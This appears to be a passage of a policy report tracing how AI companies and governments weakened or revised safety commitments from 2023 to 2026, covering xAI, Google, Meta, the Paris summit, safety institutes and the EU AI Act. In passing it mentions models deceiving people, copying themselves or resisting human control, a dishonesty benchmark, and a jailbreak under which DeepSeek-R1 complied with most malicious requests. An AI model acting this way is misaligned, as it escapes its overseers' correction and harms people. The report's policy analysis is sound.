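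The updated version was more than three months late. In July 2025, before publishing it, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had said in its draft that it would share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues report that the draft contained specific capability thresholds and that Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking. The final policy, published in August, no longer included those thresholds.

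The Seoul text requires companies to give reasons for changes, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for xAI's revision. It is therefore hard to rule out that xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had crossed them, though the sequence of events doesn't prove it. The company may have decided that the tests behind the thresholds were poor, and it could argue that the draft never covered Grok 4.

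The final policy, dated 20 August (xAI, 2025), was weaker than the draft in other ways. In the draft, xAI committed to letting outside red teams test its safeguards, but the final policy said only that it "may" give qualified outsiders fuller versions of its publications. The draft also committed xAI to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency, which the final policy changed to "may".

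xAI did set a numerical limit for the risk that a model might act against its developers' intentions. It would release a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The limit is also too loose to be useful, since a model could lie in 49% of the tests and pass.

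By the definitions used here, xAI bent its promise in February, when it met the deadline with a draft that exempted its current models, and revised the promise in August. R1 is unlikely to have caused either change, because xAI had been slow to write safety policies before R1's release in January 2025 and never cited DeepSeek as a reason.

xAI has since changed the policy twice more. xAI (2025) published a new framework at the end of December, which it said complied with California's law on frontier AI, and xAI (2026) issued another version that took effect on 30 June. The Future of Life Institute based its D grade on the August 2025 policy, so the grade may not reflect the current one.

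### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

The main dispute about Google was over when it published safety information. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, on 25 March 2025 and called it "experimental". Within days, anyone could use it free in the Gemini app. Google did not publish a model card until mid-April, about three weeks after the release, and the first version included little about tests for dangerous abilities. Google published a fuller report at the end of April.

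In an open letter in August, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British MPs and peers accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, and to publish its safety evaluations on a clear schedule. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute. It had earlier said that the model card was missing because the release was experimental, and that full documentation would come when the model became generally available.

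The wording of the Seoul commitments supports Google on the timing of the model card. The signers promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and limitations and on how they were implementing their commitments, but they set no time limit, so a card published three weeks late still counts. The MPs have the better argument about the "experimental" label, because nothing in the text exempts experimental models, and a model that millions of people can use is deployed in any ordinary sense. Google had also called Bard experimental in 2023, when it explained why internal reviewers had no power to block the launch.

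Google therefore did not fully keep its promise. The delay mattered because people need to know about a model's dangers when they start using it, and by mid-April they had been using this one for weeks. Google faced pressure from several rivals that spring, and there is no good evidence that DeepSeek in particular caused the delay.

Google's current framework addresses part of the problem. The company now says it will assess a new frontier model for critical capabilities before first releasing it outside the company. It makes an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to "a small number of trusted testers", a description that would not fit an experimental model offered to everyone. But the MPs were asking to see the results of the assessment, and this is a promise to do it on time, which Google says it also did in 2025.

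### Google's later revisions

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework, in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The framework centres on "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions.

In the third version, from September 2025, Google added a level for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and said more about models that might resist human control. Google DeepMind (2025) also said it had "sharpened" its definitions, but Stelling and colleagues concluded the opposite. They found that, besides dropping the example of a doubling in research speed, Google had merged two hacking thresholds into one and removed some specific examples of dangerous biological abilities. It had also replaced the names of three internal councils that reviewed safety decisions with the phrase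 "appropriate governance function".

Google published an explanation with this version, so it partly met the Seoul requirement. But it justified removing the definition's only number by calling the definition sharper, which is a weak reason. Anthropic gave a much longer explanation in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, so critics could at least argue with its reasons.

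The fourth version is stronger in some respects. Google added "tracked capability levels", which trigger precautions when a risk is significant but not yet severe, and raised its security standard against insiders and well-funded thieves. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomed both changes. The reviewer also complained that the framework still doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. This is a large omission because the framework is sometimes supposed to stop a release.

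### Competitor clauses

The February 2025 version of Google's framework included a clause about competitors, under which the company's adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google published this version on the day it dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, so here too R1 was probably too recent to have been the cause.

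The clause has since moved from the introduction into the rules for individual decisions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets Google consider the abilities and safeguards of other public models when its own model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Google reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google can also accept weaker security for its model weights than it recommends, if others protect similar models no better.

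In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" level of risk if no safeguard could reduce the danger. But a model reaches that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model would not count as critical, however dangerous it was, if criminals could do the same damage with a rival's model.

Meta replaced that policy in April 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which adds loss of control to the earlier categories of hacking and chemical and biological weapons. Meta calls the framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" and promises new safety reports. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Meta expects the safeguards on a model with public weights to withstand an attacker who trains the model further. That addresses the main weakness of open releases like R1. But the institute's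 reviewers found that Meta had retreated from its promise to pause, and that the new framework gives the board no power over releases.

The reviewers made the same complaint about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They feared a race to the bottom in which each company would use the others' lower standards to justify lowering its own.

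A reasonable argument for competitor clauses is that a company loses customers and protects almost nobody by withholding a dangerous ability that is already free to download. Stelling and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, which warns that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. The Seoul text may allow competitor clauses, since it lets companies define thresholds using "other relevant risk factors".

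Every company can use this reasoning at the same time. Suppose five companies each release a model that adds only a little to the danger from the models already available. Each decision looks harmless, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next company. The signers in Seoul promised to keep the risk from their models below a fixed threshold, but under a competitor clause that threshold can move each time another company releases a model.

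Open weights make this worse. A company can improve the safeguards on a private model, which raises the standard its rivals have to compare themselves with, but nobody can improve the safeguards on the copies of R1 that people have already downloaded. As long as R1 is roughly as capable as the model under review, a company with a competitor clause can cite it as a reason to do less. R1 is now too old to be compared with the best models, but companies can cite newer open-weight models instead. DeepSeek could therefore weaken its rivals' commitments even if they all followed their own frameworks.

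## The Paris summit of February 2025

In Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union had also planned to draft proposals, for consideration before the Paris summit, on the thresholds at which the risk from an AI model counts as severe. The summit opened on 10 February 2025, two weeks after the panic over DeepSeek-R1. Its declaration contained no such thresholds, and the leaders who spoke there mostly called for more investment and lighter regulation.

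France had decided to move the summits away from safety by July 2024, six months before R1 came out, and the American position followed from Trump's election. People at the summit talked about DeepSeek a great deal, but R1 mainly affected how Europeans talked about their own chances in the AI race.

### What governments agreed at Bletchley and in Seoul

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said that companies building unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" to make them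 safe, including by testing them.

The governments resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on these risks, including at "future international AI Safety Summits", but promised no specific action. The declaration's value was mostly diplomatic, since the two main rivals in AI had accepted the same description of the danger.

On the first day of the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed a declaration and the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which affirmed the importance of working together on safety research. The next day, ministers agreed the AI Seoul Summit's more specific *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It said a model could pose a severe risk if it were able to help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical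 or biological weapons, or to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex (2024).

The ministers planned to write testing guidelines together through their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that evaluate advanced models. They also planned to identify thresholds beyond which a model would pose a severe risk without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit. The wording was cautious, but it described a definite task with a date, which the Bletchley text had lacked.

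The final version of an international scientific report on AI risks came out before the Paris summit, as planned. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who had signed the pause letter, coordinated the work of more than a hundred contributors and spent the week of the summit discussing the report at side events.

### What the Paris declaration left out

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is mainly about access to AI, jobs, the environment and international cooperation. It praises the earlier summits' work on safety but adds little to it.

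| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks", including help with chemical and biological weapons and evading human oversight | No severe risks described; mentions risks to "information integrity" |
| Testing | Developers' responsibility, with "tools for safety testing" to follow | Governments to collaborate on "safety testing guidelines" | No new plan |
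| Thresholds | None | Proposals planned before Paris | None |
| United States and Britain | Joined | Joined | Declined |
| China | Joined | Attended only | Joined |

*France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, judged that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. That slightly overstates the change, because the declaration still calls for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" and notes the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits. But a government could endorse that language without having any view on biological weapons or loss of control.

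The plan to agree on thresholds lapsed under the definitions used in this report. France, which had joined the plan in Seoul, hosted the summit where it was dropped.

The size of the meeting is a partial excuse. Britain had limited Bletchley to about 100 people from 30 countries, while France invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, which made consensus much harder. But France could have published a separate text on severe risks for the countries that wanted one. Governments had done this in Seoul, where different documents had different signatories.

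The signatories in Paris also launched a platform for "public interest AI" to help countries without large AI companies, and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. Several countries joined a $400 million partnership to support uses such as healthcare, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. The companies that had written safety frameworks for the Paris deadline did not present them there, and CSIS observed that they used the summit to show new products instead.

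### Vance's speech

The US vice president, J.D. Vance, addressed the leaders on 11 February and directly rejected the purpose of the earlier summits. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He later said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and that countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories.

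Vance promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that the administration would avoid excessive regulation, that AI would stay free of ideological bias, and that American workers would benefit from it. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act and its data protection regulation, GDPR, and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

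His main argument against safety rules was that established companies often ask for them. When a dominant company requests regulation, he said, politicians should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the company. This is a reasonable question, because large companies can afford lawyers and audits that a startup cannot. The objection is weaker against the plan from Seoul, which concerned only frontier models, because most of the companies able to build those were already large or very well funded.

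Near the end Vance added that not all safety concerns "go out the window", but that leaders had to focus on the opportunity.

Vance warned against cheap technology that authoritarian governments subsidise and export, and told his audience that "if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product." He was probably alluding to DeepSeek's free chatbot, though he never mentioned DeepSeek or China by name and his examples were CCTV cameras and 5G equipment. DeepSeek may have given him a topical illustration, but the policy was older. He cited Trump's executive order on AI, signed on 23 January, four days before the market panic.

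### Europe's turn to investment

European leaders were more polite about regulation, but they too had come to talk about growth. President Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the summit with Indian prime minister Narendra Modi, announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. He promised to build data centres with the same urgency as the restoration of Notre-Dame. Hallam (2025) explains in *Macron says France will apply 'Notre Dame strategy' on AI* that this meant committing to a clear timeline and meeting it.

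Macron also promised simpler rules. He said Europe had to "resynchronise with the rest of the world", and the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, promised to apply EU laws in a business-friendly way, according to Gulf Times' *France, EU promise to cut red tape on tech at AI summit*. In a CNN interview carried by Egypt Independent, Macron spoke more bluntly of "killing some crazy regulations".

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced €50 billion of public money for AI. Companies pledged another €150 billion over five years, according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). She spoke directly after Vance, who had already left.

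The EU's AI Act, which covers the most powerful models, was still law after the summit, and the delays to parts of it came later. Macron said in his closing speech that Europe needed regulation for people to trust AI, DW reported. But he was now presenting regulation mainly as something for Europe to cut back, and he did so at the one regular meeting where governments had been discussing the dangers of advanced AI.

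### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

About 60 governments endorsed the declaration, but the United States, home of most leading AI companies, and the United Kingdom, which had started the summits, did not. CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs as endorsers, while the Law Gazette counted 60 national governments plus the EU and the African Union.

The United States gave no official reasons for not signing the summit statement. According to CSIS, American officials reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These objections fit Trump's policies on many other subjects, so the AI race isn't needed to explain them.

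Britain's stated reason was nearly the opposite of Washington's objection that the text asked for too much. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the declaration, but that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. Twycross (2025), a British minister, repeated the explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords five months later.

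Britain's complaint was fair, since the declaration left out the security risks that the Bletchley summit had focused on. But it was an odd reason to reject a non-binding text that Britain mostly supported. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

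Many people suspected that Britain refused to sign the declaration to please Trump and avoid tariffs. Downing Street denied following the American decision and said the declaration did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* calls the theory about Trump convenient and looks for domestic causes instead. It notes that many people saw the refusal as a reversal of the Labour government's plan to regulate AI, an impression that grew when the government later delayed its AI bill indefinitely. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right. Neither the British nor the American government cited DeepSeek as a reason for not signing.

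### How people judged the summit

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the declaration because it was so vague. Its president, Max Tegmark, saw Paris as a retreat from Bletchley. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford thought France had set out to change the subject from safety to winning the race.

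Others were pleased for the same reason. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised Vance for rejecting a precautionary approach to regulation. James Manyika of Google welcomed the attention to AI's benefits.

A third view was that the first two summits had been too narrow. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from the "AI safety" approach, though they were disappointed by the lack of progress on governance. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* called Macron's broader ambitions commendable, but asked in its subtitle whether the summit meant "au revoir" to global AI safety.

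The case for a broader summit is strong. Most countries will never build a frontier model, and their governments have good reason to care more about whether their citizens can use AI and keep their jobs. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, had asked what a discussion of red-teaming meant to ordinary people around the world, and wanted to talk about using AI to detect cancer and improve schools.

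But the summit could have broadened its agenda without abandoning the work on severe risks. The Seoul ministers had covered safety, innovation and inclusivity in one document of a few pages. A biological attack would also harm countries with no AI industry, which are even less able than the United States or Britain to test the models themselves. So the critics seem right about what Paris omitted, even if its supporters are right that the earlier summits had neglected most of the world.

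### Whether DeepSeek changed the agenda

The Associated Press reported that DeepSeek and Trump's ambitions were overshadowing the summit, in a story carried by Value the Markets as *Trump's AI ambition and China's DeepSeek overshadow an AI summit in Paris*. *How DeepSeek is looming over Paris AI* (2025), a reposted newsletter, described governments putting national sovereignty ahead of safety. It quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who thought people had exaggerated DeepSeek's savings but said the company "changes things on a geopolitical scale".

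In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, the Stanford professor Rob Reich gave three causes for the shift from risk to opportunity and national self-interest: DeepSeek, France's ambitions in AI, and the movement for open-source models.

The best account from officials is in Kritik Bakış's *The 15 days that upended Macron’s vision for European AI* (2025), a repost of a Politico article. On 21 January Trump announced Stargate, the $500 billion infrastructure plan, and French technologists despaired of raising so much. Soon afterwards, DeepSeek's success suggested that a company could compete without that much money. Bruno Bonnell, who runs the French public investment body France 2030, called both events "wakeup calls". The article concludes that they turned a summit about accessible AI into a showcase for European companies.

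DeepSeek therefore seems to have encouraged the Europeans more than it frightened them. A French official who helped organise the summit told The Irish Times (*Europe tries to close the large gap as the global AI race intensifies*, 2025) that some players wanted everyone to think the race was over, and that the news from China proved otherwise. Macron called for more spending, although the same news could have supported a call for less.

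This evidence explains the change in focus from accessible AI to European industry, but not why severe risk was missing, because France had already removed it. In May 2024, leaders at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) were looking forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France, so "safety" was already gone from the name eight months before R1.

Bouverot explained the summit's name that July on a podcast, Washington AI Network (2024). She said the word "safety" tends to focus people on risks and so prevents them from being "on the front foot". She wanted the summit to take stock of existing voluntary commitments without adding more, and her main goal was public interest AI. The Paris summit came close to this plan, which she described before DeepSeek had released V3 or R1.

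France's reasons were older still. Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, wrote that the country had "deprioritized" frontier risks and had almost caused the AI Act to fail by trying to weaken its rules on powerful models. A French government commission, which Bouverot co-chaired, had largely dismissed the gravest risks as hype and suggested that talk of them served to justify barriers against new competitors. In Paris, Vance made much the same argument about incumbents, although the French were worried mainly about American ones.

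So R1 came too late to have caused France's decision to play down severe risk. It also does little to explain the American position, since Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal Biden's order. One of Macron's aides said before the summit that there was "a reset in the U.S.", and French officials were already warning that some countries might not sign.

R1 came out early enough to have contributed to the European enthusiasm of early February, and officials cited it, but Stargate was probably enough to explain that enthusiasm by itself. Macron presented the €109 billion investment as France's answer to Stargate, according to Semafor's *Paris hosts AI summit as France looks to challenge US dominance*, and heads of French technology companies had warned him over lunch in mid-January that Europe was losing the race. The investment also included a data centre costing at least €30 billion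 that France agreed with the United Arab Emirates on 6 February. Countries do not usually arrange a deal that large in ten days, so talks probably began earlier.

The declaration's history supports the same conclusion. According to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), officials in Brussels asked EU governments to endorse the text on 4 February, eight days after the market fell, so France must have negotiated most of it earlier. Drafts from before R1's release on 20 January would show whether anyone later removed a passage on severe risk. But in July Bouverot had already ruled out new commitments, so those drafts may have contained little about severe risk.

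DeepSeek prompted one argument about safety in Paris. Fu Ying, a former Chinese ambassador to Britain, defended open-source AI on a panel with Bengio, who replied that it left the technology open to criminals. Bengio conceded that outsiders could find problems in DeepSeek's model more easily than in ChatGPT, because OpenAI keeps its code secret. A government that wanted thresholds for severe risk could have cited R1's public weights to support them, but the leaders' declaration did not address the point.

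### New Delhi and the next summit

After Paris, some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for the summits to end because this one had achieved so little. The series continued, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the Global South. Bombourg (2026), in the technology newsletter *Week 8*, noted that Macron's tone had changed dramatically since Paris, where he had promoted investment and a softer AI Act. In New Delhi he defended European regulation and spoke about protecting children online.

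The United States and Britain both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which dealt mainly with access to AI and economic growth and treated security measures as voluntary. This made it easier to accept than a text on severe risks would have been. The governments did not revive the thresholds they had planned in Seoul.

Companies did make new promises, which Bouverot had not wanted in Paris. Indian and foreign developers agreed to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI, and to improve the testing of models in different languages and cultural settings. Such testing could make models safer, since safeguards that work in English sometimes fail in other languages. But neither promise covers what a company should do if its model turns out to be dangerous, which was the central question in Seoul.

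Governments began addressing severe risks again later in 2026, mostly outside the summits, through the White House accord and US-China talks about AI incidents. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

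## Laws and safety institutes in the United States, Britain and the European Union

A government can break a summit declaration without penalty, but it can also pass domestic rules that companies must obey. After ChatGPT's release, the United States ordered developers to report on their strongest models, the US and Britain set up institutes to test such models, and the EU extended its draft AI law to cover them.

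By December 2026 the American reporting duty had ended. The safety institutes had new names and were testing more models than before, though the American one had stopped publishing its results. The EU had kept its rules for the most powerful models and postponed others, and California had turned several voluntary promises into law. Officials who loosened rules often cited competitiveness but seldom mentioned DeepSeek.

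### Biden's order and what replaced it

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. Most of it directed federal agencies to write guidelines and reports. The main exception was a reporting requirement for companies, based on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

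The duty applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", large general models that could seriously help with tasks such as making biological weapons or hacking, or that could evade human control. Until the Commerce Department chose its own criteria, the order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and their red-teaming results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters.

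The order set no standard that a model had to pass, and the reporting duty gave no official the power to block a release. A company could have reported that its model helped novices make a pathogen and still released the model. The main gain over the voluntary White House commitments of that July was that companies had to share test results with the government.

A model like DeepSeek's would have fallen below Biden's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter (learned number) for each token of training text. DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Biden could not have bound a company in Hangzhou anyway, but an American company that trained a similar model with as little computation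 would not have had to report it.

Trump revoked the order hours after his inauguration, one of nearly 80 Biden-era actions he cancelled that day, according to Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden’s AI executive order* (2025). The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. The revocation therefore stopped the safety and transparency requirements at once, as Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported. By the definitions used here, the reporting duty lapsed, and the Republican platform of 2024 explains why. The next day, The Washington Times (2025) mentioned a Chinese firm's new gains in AI as a sign that competitors were pressing ahead, not as Trump's reason for revoking the order.

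Three days later Trump signed a short replacement. The order told departments to review what they had done under Biden's order, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*. The law firm Davis Polk quotes the new order's aim to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. So the administration did give competition as its reason, but before the market panic over R1. The new order contained no reporting duty, and for the next 16 months the government relied mainly on voluntary testing agreements.

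### Britain's institute

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. Britain renamed its institute first. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He called this a logical next step that would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*.

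After its change of name, the institute still covered most of the severe risks discussed at Bletchley, but it dropped some subjects and added others. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

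The government cited growth as one reason for the change, but ministers also used growth to argue for testing. In a statement reproduced in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle wrote that none of the prosperity he hoped for was possible unless Britain could mitigate AI's risks.

Britain seems to have widened its testing. In the speech announcing the new name, Kyle praised American companies for taking security seriously, then said he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed". He gave this instruction 18 days after the market fell over R1, by then the best-known foreign open model. DeepSeek probably influenced his decision, and if so, the second shock led Britain to test more. Kyle also said that Britain would share the results with its allies but could not discuss them publicly.

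### The American institute

The US institute survived the revocation of Biden's order because it had a separate legal basis, as the business research group The Conference Board pointed out at the time. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint was odd because the old institute wrote voluntary guidelines and tested models only with their developers' consent.

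Lutnick's list of tasks departed less from the institute's earlier work than his language did. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and test for dangers such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden flaws in the AI systems of America's adversaries and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) noted that testing and guidance would continue. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard Kennedy School, saw the removal of the word "safety" as a shift from managing long-term risk to pursuing speed and global competitiveness.

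The institute's work is better evidence than its change of name. Before the change, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and later that year it published joint tests with its British counterpart of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. By 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre. It had also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, which makes a model's capabilities easier to assess. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements to fit Trump's priorities.

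In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models, including R1. With a common jailbreak, an updated version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. CAISI had a motive to find faults in a Chinese model because Lutnick had told it to promote American AI, but anyone could download the same weights and repeat the test.

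In 2026 the centre lost much of its independence and stopped publishing. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the testing agreements without explanation. In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

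Members of both parties objected. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish its research (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna demanded to know why CAISI had no permanent director. His letter cites a preliminary evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by the American and British institutes, so they were still testing Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

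By November the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the head of NIST was running it temporarily. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration also planned to move three senior officials to the White House. Critics feared political interference with the findings, while others hoped that being closer to Trump would bring the centre more money.

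Both countries continued testing frontier models after the rebrandings, and the number or range of tests grew in each. Secret tests can still make models safer, because the testers can tell a developer what to fix. But they do little to hold a company to its promises, because outsiders cannot compare its claims with the government's results.

### The EU's liability proposal

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and a companion directive on liability in September 2022, both before ChatGPT's release. The liability directive would have helped people sue over harm caused by AI. Because victims often cannot see how a system reached its output, the directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm.

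On 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit, the Commission put the directive on a list of proposals to withdraw. Officially, it saw no prospect of agreement among governments and Parliament. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, told the Financial Times that Europe was cutting rules to become more competitive and denied that it was giving in to American pressure. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament who led its work on the directive, said the withdrawal would benefit only large technology companies.

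Competitiveness was one of the stated reasons the proposal lapsed, but it was already a concern before R1. Mario Draghi's report on the EU's economy, which blamed heavy regulation for holding back technology companies, came out in September 2024. The lapse can therefore be explained without R1. A revised law on defective products, which covers software and applies from 9 December 2026, will give victims some protection, but they will still have to show that the product was defective.

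### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

ChatGPT had more influence on the AI Act itself. The Commission's 2021 draft dealt mainly with particular uses of AI and barely addressed general-purpose models. EU governments had drafted some rules for these models before ChatGPT came out, but legislators expanded them considerably during 2023.

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Every developer must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive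 order, but still three times the estimated figure for DeepSeek-V3. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that covers the code and California's law.

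The code comes close to requiring companies to stop when risks are too high. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and otherwise to take measures such as restricting or withdrawing it. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, which gives it wide discretion. But the AI Act lets the Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

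The EU kept these rules and did not postpone them after R1, despite the talk in Paris of cutting regulation and complaints about the Act from Meta and many European companies.

### The postponed high-risk duties

The EU delayed the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses borrowers or controls safety equipment. The rules will require providers to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. These duties depend on what a system is used for, so they can cover simple programs that are not frontier AI.

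The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the first group by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

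In July 2025 a Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause. That November the Commission proposed one, saying that the technical standards companies needed were late and that simpler rules would make European businesses more competitive. The late standards would have justified some delay even without any rivalry, since a company cannot easily comply with an unfinished standard. By the definitions used here, the EU openly revised this part of the Act. The same package also tightened the rules by banning apps that create fake nude images of people.

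### What California made compulsory

After Vance's speech in Paris, the policy analyst Amit Elazari suggested in CyberScoop's *In Paris, U.S. signals shift from AI safety to deregulation* (2025) that California and New York might lead on AI safety while the federal government stepped back. Both states passed AI safety laws within the year.

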